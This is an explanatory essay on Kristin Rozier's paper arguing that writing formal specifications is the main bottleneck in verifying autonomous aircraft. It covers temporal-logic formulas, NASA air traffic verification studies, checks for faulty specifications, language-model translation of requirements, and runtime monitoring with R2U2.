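# Kristin Yvonne Rozier's "Specification: The Biggest Bottleneck in Formal Methods and Autonomy"

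## The claim and the NASA studies behind it

*Specification: The Biggest Bottleneck in Formal Methods and Autonomy* (2016) is a paper by Kristin Yvonne Rozier, an aerospace engineer and computer scientist at Iowa State University who had worked at NASA for more than a decade. It is about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does it. Rozier holds that the proof techniques now work on full-scale systems, but that writing the specifications is still slow and difficult. The problem is acute for autonomous aircraft, which need an exact description of correct behaviour for two tasks. Engineers have to show before the first flight that the autopilot behaves correctly, and the aircraft has to detect and handle in flight any failures that engineers could not rule out beforehand.

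### Specifications, models and model checking

Rozier distinguishes a specification from a system model. A specification, φ, is a precise statement, usually a logical formula, of behaviour the system must show. A system model, M, is a mathematical description of how the system works. Verification checks whether every behaviour of M satisfies φ, which logicians write as M ⊨ φ.

Most of the paper's examples use Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. It adds to ordinary logic such operators as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). Zhao and Rozier (2012), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, studied an air traffic system in which a ground computer raises an alert when two aircraft are about to come too close to each other. One of their requirements, slightly simplified, is:

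□(alert → ◇ ¬alert)

The formula means that every alert eventually ends. Its inner part, ◇ ¬alert, is true if the alert is off now or at some later moment. The arrow requires this only when the alert is on, and □ applies that requirement to every moment of the flight.

A model checker is a program that searches all behaviours of M for one that breaks φ. It negates φ, combines the negation with M, and looks for a behaviour that satisfies both. If there is none, M ⊨ φ holds. Otherwise, it prints that behaviour as a counterexample, here a sequence of events in which the alert turns on and never turns off.

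The formula sets no time limit, so an alert that lasts an hour satisfies it. Mission-time LTL (MLTL) puts finite time bounds on the operators, so ◇[0,60] ¬alert requires the alert to end within 60 time steps.

### The claim and its origin

A model checker tests whether a system model M satisfies a specification φ. If φ leaves out a requirement, even a correct proof of M ⊨ φ gives no assurance about that requirement. Rozier invokes the rule "garbage in, garbage out" and calls specification "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. The title omits "arguably", but the abstract and conclusion include it. The paper also makes a broader claim, that "inputs to formal analysis are the biggest challenge". Inputs means both M and φ, and the difference between the two claims matters when weighing the evidence.

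By 2016, Zhao and Rozier had already written that formalization becomes a bottleneck when engineers did not build a system on formal foundations from the start. In 2014 Rozier and Julia Badger held a panel on the future of specification at the NASA Formal Methods symposium, and Badger prompted the framing of the problem as a series of questions. Rozier gave a short version at a National Science Foundation workshop in May 2016, then an invited talk on 18 July 2016 at VSTTE, a conference on verified software. The paper expands that talk and covers four questions: where specifications will come from, how to measure their quality, how to use them and how to organize them. It is a position paper with no new experiment. Its evidence is experience at NASA, some cost figures from other people's work, and the hours spent on two air traffic projects.

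Rozier singles out φ, although M is also hard to produce, because of synthesis, the automatic construction of a system that satisfies a given φ. In model checking, engineers design M, check it, and redesign it whenever the check fails, and each round is expensive. Synthesis avoids this cycle by building M from φ so that M ⊨ φ holds by construction. In 2016 synthesis tools handled much smaller problems than model checkers did, but Rozier expected them to improve and eventually to "solve half of the inputs bottleneck".

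Synthesis still needs φ as its input, so that half of the problem remains. Synthesis arguably makes a good φ more important. When people write M and φ separately, a mistake in φ may show up as a conflict with M, which somebody will investigate. A synthesis tool given the same φ builds the mistake into the system, with no conflict to reveal it. Rozier concludes that the field needs "LTL Genesis", some way of producing the formulas themselves, but the paper offers no method for doing so.

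### Requirements at NASA and the price of late faults

Rozier reports that requirements documents at NASA, the obvious source for the formulas, are often no help. Some critical systems never get anything that a formal methods researcher would accept as a set of requirements. In other projects, the requirements appear only at the testing phase, too late to influence the design. Requirements that exist early often mix levels of detail and purposes. A single sentence may combine how the system is defined, how it should behave, and "legal-speak" on why it satisfies the rules. Before turning such a sentence into a formula, a logician has to decide which part of it is the requirement.

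This is an insider's testimony, without counts, but other sources support it. For *Comparing Different Functional Allocations in Automated Air Traffic Control Design*, Mattarei, Cimatti and colleagues worked with Rozier from a NASA research plan. They had to choose the level of detail themselves because the plan's informal specification was, in their words, "very abstract". In a NASA study cited in *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* (Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues, 2013), 33% of requirements errors were missing requirements, 24% were incorrect ones and 21% were incomplete ones. Ambiguity and inconsistency, which a careful reader of the document might catch, together made up 11%.

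Rozier also uses NASA's successes to show what formal methods can do once specifications exist. The team behind LADEE, a mission to study the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust, started by specifying requirements, refined them by analyzing them against models, and automatically generated flight software from the verified models. Copilot, a NASA language and compiler unrelated to the AI assistants of that name, turns specifications into small programs that monitor a system while it runs. These programs have flown on an Edge 540 aircraft.

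Rozier cites slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory on the cost of doing without early specifications. By these estimates, engineers introduce 70% of faults in the early design phases but find only 3.5% then and the rest later, in integration and testing. Removing a fault in the final acceptance or operation phase costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it in early design.

The figures are older than the slides, and part of the support for the 70% is more than forty years old. Feiler (2013), in *Architecture Centric Strategies for Addressing Challenges in Software reliant Safety critical Systems*, a talk from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, shows a chart with the same 300 to 1,000 and the same wording, "estimated nominal cost for fault removal". Some months earlier, Feiler and colleagues at the institute had given the 70% and said that 80% of errors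 stay hidden until system integration or later. (The 80% is compatible with Rozier's 96.5% if hers also counts faults that surface in unit testing.) Feiler and colleagues credit four earlier works, including a 1981 work by the software engineer Barry Boehm and NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002). Berry (2004), in *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, also credits Boehm, among others, for a range of 65 to 75%.

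The multiplier has weaker support. In *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001), Steve McConnell wrote that the highest published ratio he had seen was 50 to 200, from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post on the ACCU programmers' blog, dismisses increases of several orders of magnitude as folklore. The blogger knows of only two datasets on the distance between making a mistake and detecting it, and adds that early detection has its own costs, which people who promise savings tend to forget. That objection applies here because writing formal specifications is a form of early detection, and its expense is Rozier's subject.

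Rozier's argument needs only that engineers make many mistakes early and notice them late, and the evidence for that is better than the evidence for the factor of 1,000. But the 70% figure doesn't measure specification errors alone either. Feiler and colleagues attribute half of it to requirements and half to architecture design, which is closer to the system model M than to the specification φ.

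### Two air traffic control studies

The hours come from NASA's work on the next air traffic control system for the United States. Zhao and Rozier examined one candidate, the Automated Airspace Concept, which has three layers of protection. The first, the AutoResolver, is ground software that looks for conflicts three to 20 minutes ahead, and human controllers pass its solutions to the pilots. A second ground system, TSAFE, handles conflicts less than three minutes away and takes over from the controller when less than a minute remains. The last layer, TCAS, runs on board each aircraft and warns of collisions less than 30 seconds away. Other teams had been verifying these components one at a time, but nobody had formally checked whether they work together, and the rules for how they should do so were written only in English.

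The pair turned the English into a model with 97 Boolean (true-or-false) variables and three aircraft, which NASA's designers agreed was enough to cover the meaningful cases. They assumed that messages always arrive and that pilots and controllers make no mistakes, so that any failure would come from the protocol. They also wrote formulas called validation properties, which restate sentences from the design description, to test whether the model matches it. A second set, called verification properties, states the safety requirements that came out of conversations with the designers.

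Two counterexamples from this work led to changes in the protocol. In one, TSAFE is about to take over two aircraft but has a manoeuvre for only one of them. Just before the handover, the controller sends a command to the other aircraft. Its pilot hears nothing from TSAFE, obeys the controller, and may fly into a new conflict. The designers added a "hold current route" message for such cases.

Checking all the properties on the full model took more than nine hours on one workstation. Checking an abstract version, which leaves out the rules governing the aircraft, took about half an hour, but any failure found there had to be checked again on the full model. Rozier compares the computing time, under 10 hours, with the more than 100 person-hours spent creating the inputs.

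The second project started from an open question at NASA about which separation tasks should fall to the ground and which to the aircraft. Mattarei and colleagues had compared a handful of arrangements using one large model. Gario, Cimatti and colleagues, again including Rozier, set out to map the whole range of designs in *Model Checking at Scale* (2016). They varied six features, including the mix of ground-controlled and self-separating aircraft, how much information they share, and which type has to give way in a conflict. This produced 20,250 possible designs. NASA's experts then reduced these to 1,620 by fixing what self-separating aircraft share and keeping only the two extremes for what ground-controlled aircraft share.

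Gario and colleagues built one model with adjustable parameters and interchangeable components, and wrote more than 130 "contracts", which are LTL statements of what each component guarantees. Software then generated all 1,620 models from this source. A cluster with 72 processor cores checked each model, which had about 10^107 states on average, against 346 properties. It also produced fault trees, which show what combinations of failures can cause problems such as two aircraft coming too close. The study reproduced two problems that NASA already knew about and found a new one. When a self-separating aircraft asks the ground for help, the aircraft around it are unaware of the request and still expect it to manoeuvre for itself.

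Rozier reports that generating the inputs for this project took over 1,000 person-hours, or over 2,000 including validation and fault trees. Automated verification, by contrast, took an average of about five minutes per design.

### What the hours measure

The first study does show a gap between human work and machine time, and the 2016 paper probably understates it. Zhao and Rozier report that interviews with system architects alone took about 100 person-hours, and that building the full and abstract models took about three person-months. At 160 hours a month, the total is roughly 580 hours of human work, about sixty times as long as the nine-hour run. This comparison understates the machine time a little, because nine hours covers only one pass through the properties, and Zhao and Rozier revised the model and formulas as they went.

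The second study is less clear-cut. Verification took 1,000 person-hours for 1,620 designs, or about 37 minutes each, against five minutes of computing, a ratio of about seven to one. When all the work is included, human time rises to about 74 minutes per design. Gario and colleagues report that validation and fault-tree computation finished within an hour for most designs and took several hours for roughly a tenth of them. Rozier puts this work at several hours per design, which would make computing time greater than human time. At three hours each, 1,620 designs would need 4,860 hours of computing, more than twice the human total.

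Rozier nevertheless writes that the automated analysis took "still far less time than specification". The claim is defensible in two ways. The designs ran in parallel, so if each occupied a single core, 4,860 hours of computing would take about three days, while 2,000 person-hours is a year's work for one engineer. An engineer's hour also costs far more than an hour on a processor core. But in total hours, the analysis took no less time than specification.

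The ratio also depends on how many designs the team chose to check. Human effort went mostly into the shared model, so checking one more design takes almost no extra labour, while computing time grows with every design added. Checking all 20,250 designs at five minutes each would have taken nearly 1,700 machine hours, more than the 1,000 person-hours spent on the inputs. In *Incremental design-space model checking via reusable reachable state approximations*, Dureja and Rozier later returned to the same 1,620 models and warned that checking designs one by one "can be inefficient or even fail to scale". Their algorithm reuses information from one design when checking the next. Over 34 safety properties, it ran 5.48 times as fast on average as checking each model from scratch, although the median speedup was only 1.75 times.

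A bigger problem for the title's claim is that the hours cover both M and φ. Where the sources describe the split, M seems to have taken more of the time. In the first study, the three person-months went into models, and the interviews served both models and formulas. In the second, Gario and colleagues call modelling "the most expensive part of the process". A strict division may not be possible, because by their own counts, the team wrote 237 of the 346 properties to validate M. Those properties are formulas, and so specifications in Rozier's sense, but writing them was also part of the modelling work.

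The hours therefore support the broader claim that preparing inputs takes more human effort than anything else in the process, but they cannot show that the specification φ is a bigger bottleneck than the model M. Rozier supports that claim with an argument about synthesis. She expects M to take less effort as tools become able to build it, but saw no comparable tool coming for φ.

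## Where formal specifications come from and how they are checked

### Six possible sources

In 2016 no method of producing formal specifications had become an industrial standard. Rozier lists six that researchers were studying:

| Source | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People write the formulas | Can be accurate, and improves thinking about the design | Steep learning curve, no automation |
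| Natural language processing of English documents | Highly automated, little to learn | Hard to measure correctness, completeness and closeness to what the designers meant |
| Mining the behaviour of an existing system | Automated | Needs code as input |
| Static analysis, which maps every path through a program | Automated | Hard to tell normal use from exceptions, or to extract what a function guarantees when it finishes |
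| Learning from a program's executions | Finds useful rules by comparing observed values with a library of patterns | Depends on which executions it sees, and may pick up irrelevant details |
| A "wizard" that guides a person through the system's features | Partly automated, and may suit today's more standardized design | Similar ideas failed to catch on |

Mining, static analysis and learning all start from an existing program. Andreas Zeller, a software engineering researcher, asked whether combining them with automatic test generation could provide "specifications for free". The tests would run the program in many ways, and the other techniques would extract specifications from its code and behaviour. Engineers would then review these, and a specification that looked wrong would indicate a defect in the program.

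Rozier calls specification mining "highly intriguing" and thinks it promising for monitoring software, but objects that it needs code. Early in a design no code exists, and an aircraft also has parts that are not software. Even where code exists, a specification mined from it describes what the program does, including its faults, so somebody still has to know what the program should do. Engineers could mine the previous version of a system instead, but then they have to work out which old behaviours apply to the new version, and at what level of detail.

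For a new design, that leaves human authors, English documents and the wizard. Of these, the translation of documents has changed most since 2016.

### Translating requirements with language models

Rozier gives two examples of translation tools, ARSENAL and VARED. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reports that ARSENAL turns English requirements into both LTL formulas and a system model. VARED, which Julia Badger and colleagues presented in 2014, is a chain of tools for analyzing requirements and includes some of the checks described below. Rozier warns that such tools have trouble with unstated assumptions, slang and mixed levels of detail, and asks whether structured English would work better. A later tool, FRET, accepts only a restricted, structured English called FRETish. This makes translation more reliable, but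 engineers have to learn the restrictions.

Large language models accept ordinary English. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested them on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, a Sun tracker and a manager for thrusters and fuel. When asked directly for a formula, GPT-4o got 49 right (43.8%). It identified 98.5% of the basic facts, such as modes and sensor readings, so most of its errors came from combining them. One requirement said that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four navigation computations. GPT-4o left out the ◇ ("eventually") and so required the output immediately. In another requirement, it interpreted "unless" as introducing a condition that must be absent from the start, but the engineers meant an event that ends the obligation.

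Ma and colleagues' own system, Req2LTL, uses the language model only to break each sentence into a tree of conditions and relations. Fixed rules then turn the tree into a formula. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy to 88.4%.

Newcomb and Ochoa tested six newer models on 15 requirements from public software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, which gave 450 formulas. Accuracy on the first try ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The most common faults were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining the basic propositions badly (29). Another 23 formulas could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

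The requirement that the models found hardest allows a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the translations were right. A typical wrong formula permits the override when neither condition holds, but leaves open what happens when one of them does. A system that always permits the override would satisfy it. (All the models in both studies are older than the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026, so accuracy has probably risen.)

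These percentages don't resolve Rozier's objection that correctness and closeness to intent are hard to measure, because in both studies people had to formalize the requirements by hand before anyone could score the models. Ma and colleagues had two annotators translate each requirement and settle disagreements by discussion, then had a senior engineer review the results. Translation by models is supposed to replace this laborious work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that no such reference answers exist for a new domain. Ma and colleagues also left out requirements with explicit deadlines, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them. MLTL is designed for such deadlines, so the 88.4% is weak evidence of how well models translate into MLTL.

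*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of four standard test sets that found further problems. In one, 76% of the test items also appeared in the training data. In two others, 31% of the items had more than one reasonable reading. For example, an instruction to go "first" to A and then to B doesn't specify whether the robot may pass through B before reaching A.

Saha and colleagues then tested Virginia's driving laws, whose sections average 273 words, compared with nine words per item in one of the standard sets. Two language models, each at two settings, translated both into formulas. All four formulas had the same meaning for 87% of the items in the standard set, but for only 25% of the laws. The laws had no reference formulas, so the team used a weaker test. They generated one short behaviour that breaks each final formula and asked human raters whether it also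 breaks the law. The raters agreed that it did for 89 of 106 laws. This test can prove a formula wrong, but it can confirm the formula for only one behaviour.

Rozier's objection therefore still applies wherever nobody has written the answers in advance, which is also where a translator would be most useful.

### Four checks on a specification

Formulas may contain mistakes whether a person or a tool writes them. Rozier describes four kinds of automated check, together called specification debugging: satisfiability, vacuity, realizability and coverage. These checks detect signs of a mistake without using any information about what the designers wanted.

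A formula is satisfiable if at least one behaviour makes it true. The formula □alert ∧ ◇¬alert is unsatisfiable because an alert cannot be always on and eventually off. An ordinary model checker can test whether a formula φ is satisfiable by using a universal model U, which contains every possible behaviour. Engineers check whether U ⊨ ¬φ, meaning that every behaviour makes φ false. If the check succeeds, φ is unsatisfiable. If it fails, φ is satisfiable, and the counterexample is a behaviour that makes it true.

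Rozier recommends running this test on φ, on ¬φ, and on the conjunction of all specifications for the system:

- If φ is unsatisfiable, every system fails it. Engineers who trust the formula will keep changing M and keep getting counterexamples.
- If ¬φ is unsatisfiable, φ is valid, which means that every system passes it. An example is ◇alert ∨ □¬alert, which says that the alert either comes on at some point or never does. Passing such a test gives no information.
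- Specifications that are fine separately may be impossible together. Take □(conflict → ◇climb), □¬climb and ◇conflict. Any two of these can hold at once, but all three cannot, so checking them in pairs would miss the problem.

The choice of tool also matters. In Rozier's earlier experiments, symbolic model checkers, which handle large sets of states at once, always gave the right answer, but none of the tools that examined states one by one always did.

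Vacuity is a subtler problem because it depends on the model M. Suppose □(p → ◇q) means "whenever there is an engine fire, the extinguisher eventually goes off", and a mistake in M prevents fires from occurring. The formula then holds in M only because p never happens. A vacuity checker detects this by testing whether each part of the formula affects the result. Here the formula still holds when the checker replaces ◇q with "false", so the proof is no evidence that the extinguisher works. The satisfiability tests cannot find this fault, since some behaviours satisfy the formula and others break it. A variant called inherent vacuity checking needs only the formulas, so it can be run before anyone has built M, but it misses many errors.

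Realizability asks whether any system could guarantee φ whatever its surroundings do. Suppose the system controls a lamp and the pilot controls a button, and write X for "at the next step". The formula

□(lamp ↔ X button)

requires the lamp to be on exactly when the pilot will press the button one step later. It is satisfiable, because the lamp and the pilot may happen to match. But no system can guarantee it, since the pilot can always look at the lamp and do the opposite. The system would have to foresee its next input.

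Realizability is a stronger test than satisfiability and takes far more computation to check. For LTL the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows as an exponential of an exponential. If a formula of length n took 2^(2^n) steps, one of length five would take about four billion steps and one of length six about 18 billion billion. Many practical tools therefore accept only a restricted class of formulas. One of them, RATSY, checks realizability through an interactive game with the engineer.

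Coverage concerns what the specifications leave out. If every formula about an alert describes how it ends and none specifies when it must start, a system whose alert never comes on will pass them all. Researchers have defined coverage by states, paths and variables, among other ways, and each definition needs its own method of measurement. These methods all look for parts of the system that do not affect the verification. Rozier cites a successful industrial use of coverage on the requirements for an aeroplane's control system.

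### Two faulty formulas in the air traffic study

Zhao and Rozier found mistakes in their own specifications while checking the Automated Airspace Concept. One mistake involved the requirement that every alert from TSAFE, the ground system for near-term conflicts, eventually ends: □(alert → ◇¬alert).

Their model also had a fairness constraint, an instruction to consider only behaviours in which some event keeps recurring. TSAFE alerts are rare, perhaps one or two a day, and the pair wanted to keep consecutive alerts separate. They therefore required the alert to be off infinitely often. With such a constraint the model checker in effect tests

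□◇¬alert → □(alert → ◇¬alert)

The left side is true when, at every moment, the alert is off or will be off later. The right side follows from that, so the whole formula is true in every model. The only possible counterexample is an alert that never ends, which the constraint excludes.

The usual satisfiability tests missed this error because they check only the formula, and the constraint is a separate statement in the model. Zhao and Rozier found it by adding the constraint to the test, which took less than a minute per formula. They replaced the constraint with a weaker one that excludes only alerts stuck forever in the early stage, when the aircraft have more than a minute before they come too close. This made an alert stuck in the urgent stage possible again, so the formula could fail. It failed on the abstract model, which allows behaviours that the protocol rules out, but held on the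 full model.

The other mistake concerned the handover of control. The designers wanted an aircraft under TSAFE's control not to carry out commands from the human controller. The first formula prohibited an aircraft from completing a controller's command while the controller was not in charge. The model checker found a counterexample in which the controller sends a command and hands the aircraft to TSAFE, and the pilot then carries out the command. This counterexample was spurious. The design allows the sequence because TSAFE's own instruction will override the earlier command.

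Zhao and Rozier rewrote the formula to require that the aircraft either carry out no command from the controller until the controller is back in charge, or eventually carry out an instruction from TSAFE. This time the counterexample was a real problem, the case described earlier in which the aircraft receives nothing from TSAFE, and it led the designers to add the "hold current route" command.

No automated check found the error in the first handover formula. Zhao and Rozier traced the counterexample by hand and compared it with the design description, a practice that they say "relies heavily on verifier's intelligence". Finding the error also depended on the formula being too strict, because a formula that is too weak doesn't produce false alarms that somebody will investigate.

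### Later checks for MLTL

Vacuity checking needs a model, but engineers who monitor a running system often have only the specifications. This makes satisfiability checking more important for MLTL, the time-bounded logic used in monitoring. In *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022) point out that a monitor with a faulty specification could abort a Mars mission that was going well. The paper extends their 2019 paper, which introduced the first complete methods for checking MLTL satisfiability.

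They prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so it is probably harder in the worst case than the same problem for ordinary LTL. The difficulty comes from the time bounds. The formula ◇[0,2] p unrolls into p ∨ X(p ∨ X p), with one X for each step. A bound of one million takes seven digits to write but unrolls into a million steps. If every interval starts at zero, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

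Li and colleagues compared several ways of translating MLTL for existing tools. Translation for Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, worked best on large problems, while translation for a model checker could be faster for intervals shorter than 100 steps. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method that is much faster on randomly generated formulas, but the older translation is still faster on some formulas from a NASA-Boeing collection.

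Another tool, WEST, helps people see what an MLTL formula means by converting it into regular expressions, which are patterns that describe all the behaviours satisfying the formula. For example, with 1 for true and S for either true or false, ◇[0,1] p becomes "1,S or S,1", which means that p holds at the first step or the second. An engineer can look through the patterns for behaviours that the formula should not allow.

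Errors in such a tool could mislead its users. Wang, Kosaian and Rozier (2025), in *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions*, therefore proved the conversion correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The development is about 7,400 lines long. They then generated a new version of WEST from the proof and compared it with the existing versions on 1,662 formulas. A verified comparison procedure confirmed that the outputs were equivalent for all but four formulas, on which it ran out of time. An older, unverified procedure found the outputs for those four equivalent.

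### Formulas that pass and are still wrong

A specification can pass all of these checks and still state the wrong requirement. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that should sort a list, where the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

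*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows how often this can happen with machine-written formulas. Of the formulas that this translation system produced, 86.2% were grammatical, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning, so at least 58% passed all three checks and were wrong. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) built a translator for robots that assembles each formula from multiple-choice answers. It always produces grammatical formulas, but they can still be wrong because the translator can choose the wrong answers.

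A program can decide whether two formulas are equivalent, but it cannot, even in principle, compare a formula with an intention, because the intention "is known only to the user", as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) puts it.

The nearest substitute is to compare the formula with the English requirement. In Amster and colleagues' method, one language model describes the formal specification in English without access to the requirement, and another judges whether the description and the requirement state the same guarantees. Averaged over matching and mismatching pairs, the method's accuracy was 88 to 93%, depending on the formal language, compared with 80 to 84% for a single model given both the requirement and the specification. They did not test temporal logic, and researchers had introduced most of the mismatches on purpose. The method also treats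 the English text as the standard, so it would not catch requirements missing from both the text and the formula. Missing requirements were the most common kind of error in the NASA study mentioned earlier.

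## Specifications for monitoring a system in operation

### Why some checks have to wait until flight

A proof that the system model M satisfies a correct formula covers only M, and engineers cannot exhaustively model and check every part of an autonomous aircraft. Sensors fail in service, and the surroundings may differ from the assumptions in M. He, Schumann and Yu also point out that techniques for verifying neural networks often give only weak guarantees. Parts that cannot be checked exhaustively need runtime verification, in which a monitor compares the system's behaviour with specifications during operation.

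Rozier's slides from February 2017 use the October 2016 crash of the European Mars lander Schiaparelli as an example. A one-second error about how long a motion sensor would stay at its maximum reading led the navigation system to calculate a negative altitude. The lander was still 3.7 kilometres up, but it released its parachute early, fired its braking thrusters and switched on systems meant for the ground. Rozier lists simple checks that could have prevented the crash: altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from kilometres to below zero in one time step. These checks would have detected the bad value, but the lander would also have needed a safe response to it.

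In the 2016 paper, Rozier wants specifications to be used throughout a system's life to guide its design, provide input to synthesis, generate tests, monitor the finished system and support its maintenance.

### Patterns for design and patterns for monitoring

A specification pattern is a template for a requirement that recurs across systems. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a well-known collection for design-time verification in 1998. Each pattern has a name, a purpose, a formula and a scope, the stretch of time over which the requirement applies. The air traffic requirement □(alert → ◇¬alert) is an instance of their "response" pattern, □(p → ◇q), applied to the whole run. To apply the pattern only after takeoff, an engineer would use □(takeoff → □(p → ◇q)).

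These formulas merge the pattern and its scope, so engineers cannot freely recombine the two. Some of the formulas also don't match their informal descriptions. In 2013 Castillos and colleagues proposed patterns built from automata, which are diagrams of states and the permitted moves between them. Their method keeps pattern and scope separate, so engineers can combine any pattern with any scope, and it guarantees that the resulting formula has the intended meaning.

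Rozier finds neither formula patterns nor automata sufficient for monitoring. Formula patterns are hard to combine at runtime. Automata are hard to take apart and to check for satisfiability or realizability, and engineers tend to think in timelines rather than automata. Both describe only temporal logic, while a monitor's specifications may also include sensor filters and probabilities.

Rozier therefore proposes five "functional patterns", which group specifications by what they check. The patterns come from experience with monitoring aircraft. The examples below are from the paper, but the formulas are illustrations for a one-hour flight, with time in seconds.

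| Pattern | Rozier's example | Illustrative formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | A laser altimeter's readings are unreliable above a certain altitude | □[0,3600] (laser_in_use → altitude ≤ ceiling) |
| Rates | If a sensor shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity, the sensor is wrong | □[0,3600] (downward_acceleration ≤ 9.8 m/s²) |
| Relationships | Pitching up and adding power should soon increase altitude | □[0,3600] ((pitch_up ∧ more_power) → ◇[0,5] climbing) |
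| Control sequences | A takeoff command should lead to engine start, taxiing, a climb and a set altitude, in that order | □[0,3600] (takeoff → ◇[0,30] (engines_on ∧ ◇[0,300] (taxiing ∧ ◇[0,60] (climbing ∧ ◇[0,120] at_altitude)))) |
| Consistency checks | The flight computer and autopilot should always agree on the current waypoint | □[0,3600] (computer_waypoint = autopilot_waypoint) |

The last formula is probably too strict, because it fails while one component is sending a new waypoint to the other. Writing □[0,3600] ◇[0,1] (computer_waypoint = autopilot_waypoint) allows a second for the two values to match. The pattern covers what to check but not how much delay to tolerate.

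The patterns also overlap. Rozier classes agreement among three altimeters as a relationship but agreement between two computers as consistency. She also classes a sudden increase in a sensor's noise as a consistency check, although it looks like a rate. These overlaps do no harm in a checklist for engineers, but a tool that generated formulas from the patterns would need exact definitions.

### R2U2 and the faulty magnetometer

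The patterns come from work with R2U2, a monitoring tool that began as a collaboration at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, explain how the tool works with the example of a fault on Swift, a NASA electric drone with a 13-foot wingspan. Swift's fluxgate magnetometer measured the strength and direction of the Earth's magnetic field. A configuration mismatch made an internal buffer overflow, corrupting more and more of the magnetometer's data packets. NASA grounded the drone for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause.

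R2U2 first turns signals into true-or-false values. It reads the magnetometer's measurements, the aircraft's rotation, and counts of all packets and of bad packets. It filters these signals and then applies simple tests, such as whether between 63 and 66 packets arrived this second.

Six temporal observers then judge these values over time. Rozier and Schumann give the formulas for four of them:

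- S1 requires a packet rate of about 64 per second.
- S2 is meant to require that bad packets are rare.
- S3 looks for a growing number of bad packets: ¬(◇[0,30] (bad ≥ 2) ∧ ◇[0,100] (bad ≥ 3)).
- S5 compares the magnetometer with the aircraft's rotation. It fails if the aircraft turns without the magnetometer registering any movement on three occasions, each two to 100 seconds after the last.

A monitor cannot always evaluate a formula about the future immediately. If x must be true for two steps in a row and is true now, the answer depends on the next step. R2U2 therefore runs two observers for every such formula. One reports "true" or "false" as soon as the data determine the answer, and the other reports "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step.

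The last stage is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables used to infer causes from symptoms. It combines the six verdicts to estimate the probability of each of five faults: a failure of the sensor itself, two kinds of transmission fault in the sensor, and two kinds of receiving fault in the flight computer. A diagnosis may depend on several observers, which may also contribute to other diagnoses.

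When Rozier and Schumann's team ran R2U2 on the data recorded by Swift, it identified the problem fast enough to have avoided the delay. Engineers already knew what the problem was by then, so the test shows that the specifications can be used to detect this fault, but not that anyone would have written them beforehand.

In tests with different faults, the network usually identified the right one. However, it could not distinguish a failed sensor from a receiver underrun, where the flight computer runs short of incoming data. Rozier and Schumann address this by encoding in the network that sensor failures are more common. This produces a definite diagnosis, but because both faults have the same symptoms, R2U2 would report a sensor failure even when the receiver was at fault.

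A simpler network for two altimeters shows how the calculation works. It starts with a 70% chance that the laser altimeter is healthy and a 90% chance that the barometric one is. A healthy altimeter always correctly shows whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and a broken one is right half the time. An inertial sensor gives the right direction 70% of the time, the wrong one 10% of the time, and no clear answer the remaining 20%.

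Suppose the laser altimeter shows a descent while the barometric altimeter and the inertial sensor show a climb. Either the aircraft is climbing and the laser altimeter is broken, or it is descending, the barometric altimeter is broken and the inertial sensor is also wrong. The second explanation requires two failures. With these numbers, Bayes' rule gives the laser altimeter a 3% chance of being healthy and the barometric altimeter a 91% chance.

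### Two published formulas that miss their meaning

Two formulas in Rozier and Schumann's overview do not match the English beside them. One is S2, which is supposed to allow no more than one bad packet every 30 seconds:

□[0,30] (bad = 0 ∨ (bad ≥ 1 U[0,30] bad = 0))

The operator U means "until". The formula requires each run of bad packets to end within 30 seconds but does not limit the number of runs. If "bad" is the number of bad packets in each second, one bad packet every other second satisfies the formula, even though that adds up to about 15 bad packets in 30 seconds. The satisfiability checks described earlier would not find this mistake.

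The other formula says what a drone must do after a landing command. If the radio link works, it has 40 seconds to touch down. If the link is lost, it has 20 seconds to reach a waiting altitude of 400 to 450 feet. Slightly simplified, the printed version is:

□(land → ((link_ok → ◇[0,40] landed) ∨ (link_lost → ◇[0,20] waiting)))

Every flight satisfies this formula. While the link works, the part about a lost link is true because its condition is false, which makes the whole "or" statement true. If the link is lost, the first part is true for the same reason. The monitor would therefore never report a violation, even if the drone ignored the command while the link worked. Replacing ∨ with ∧ ("and") gives the intended rule.

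Rozier's recommended test of the negated formula could catch this error, but only if the engineer adds a constraint that the link cannot be both working and lost. Otherwise, the tool will find an impossible flight in which the link is both, and report that the formula can fail. The faulty alert formula in the air traffic study needed a similar constraint.

### Storing specifications as a graph

If engineers follow Rozier's advice and write specifications for every component, level of detail and stage of design, they will soon have too many to manage by hand. They will need to search and reuse these specifications, pair each formula with its English version, and keep requirements (φ) separate from descriptions of the system (M).

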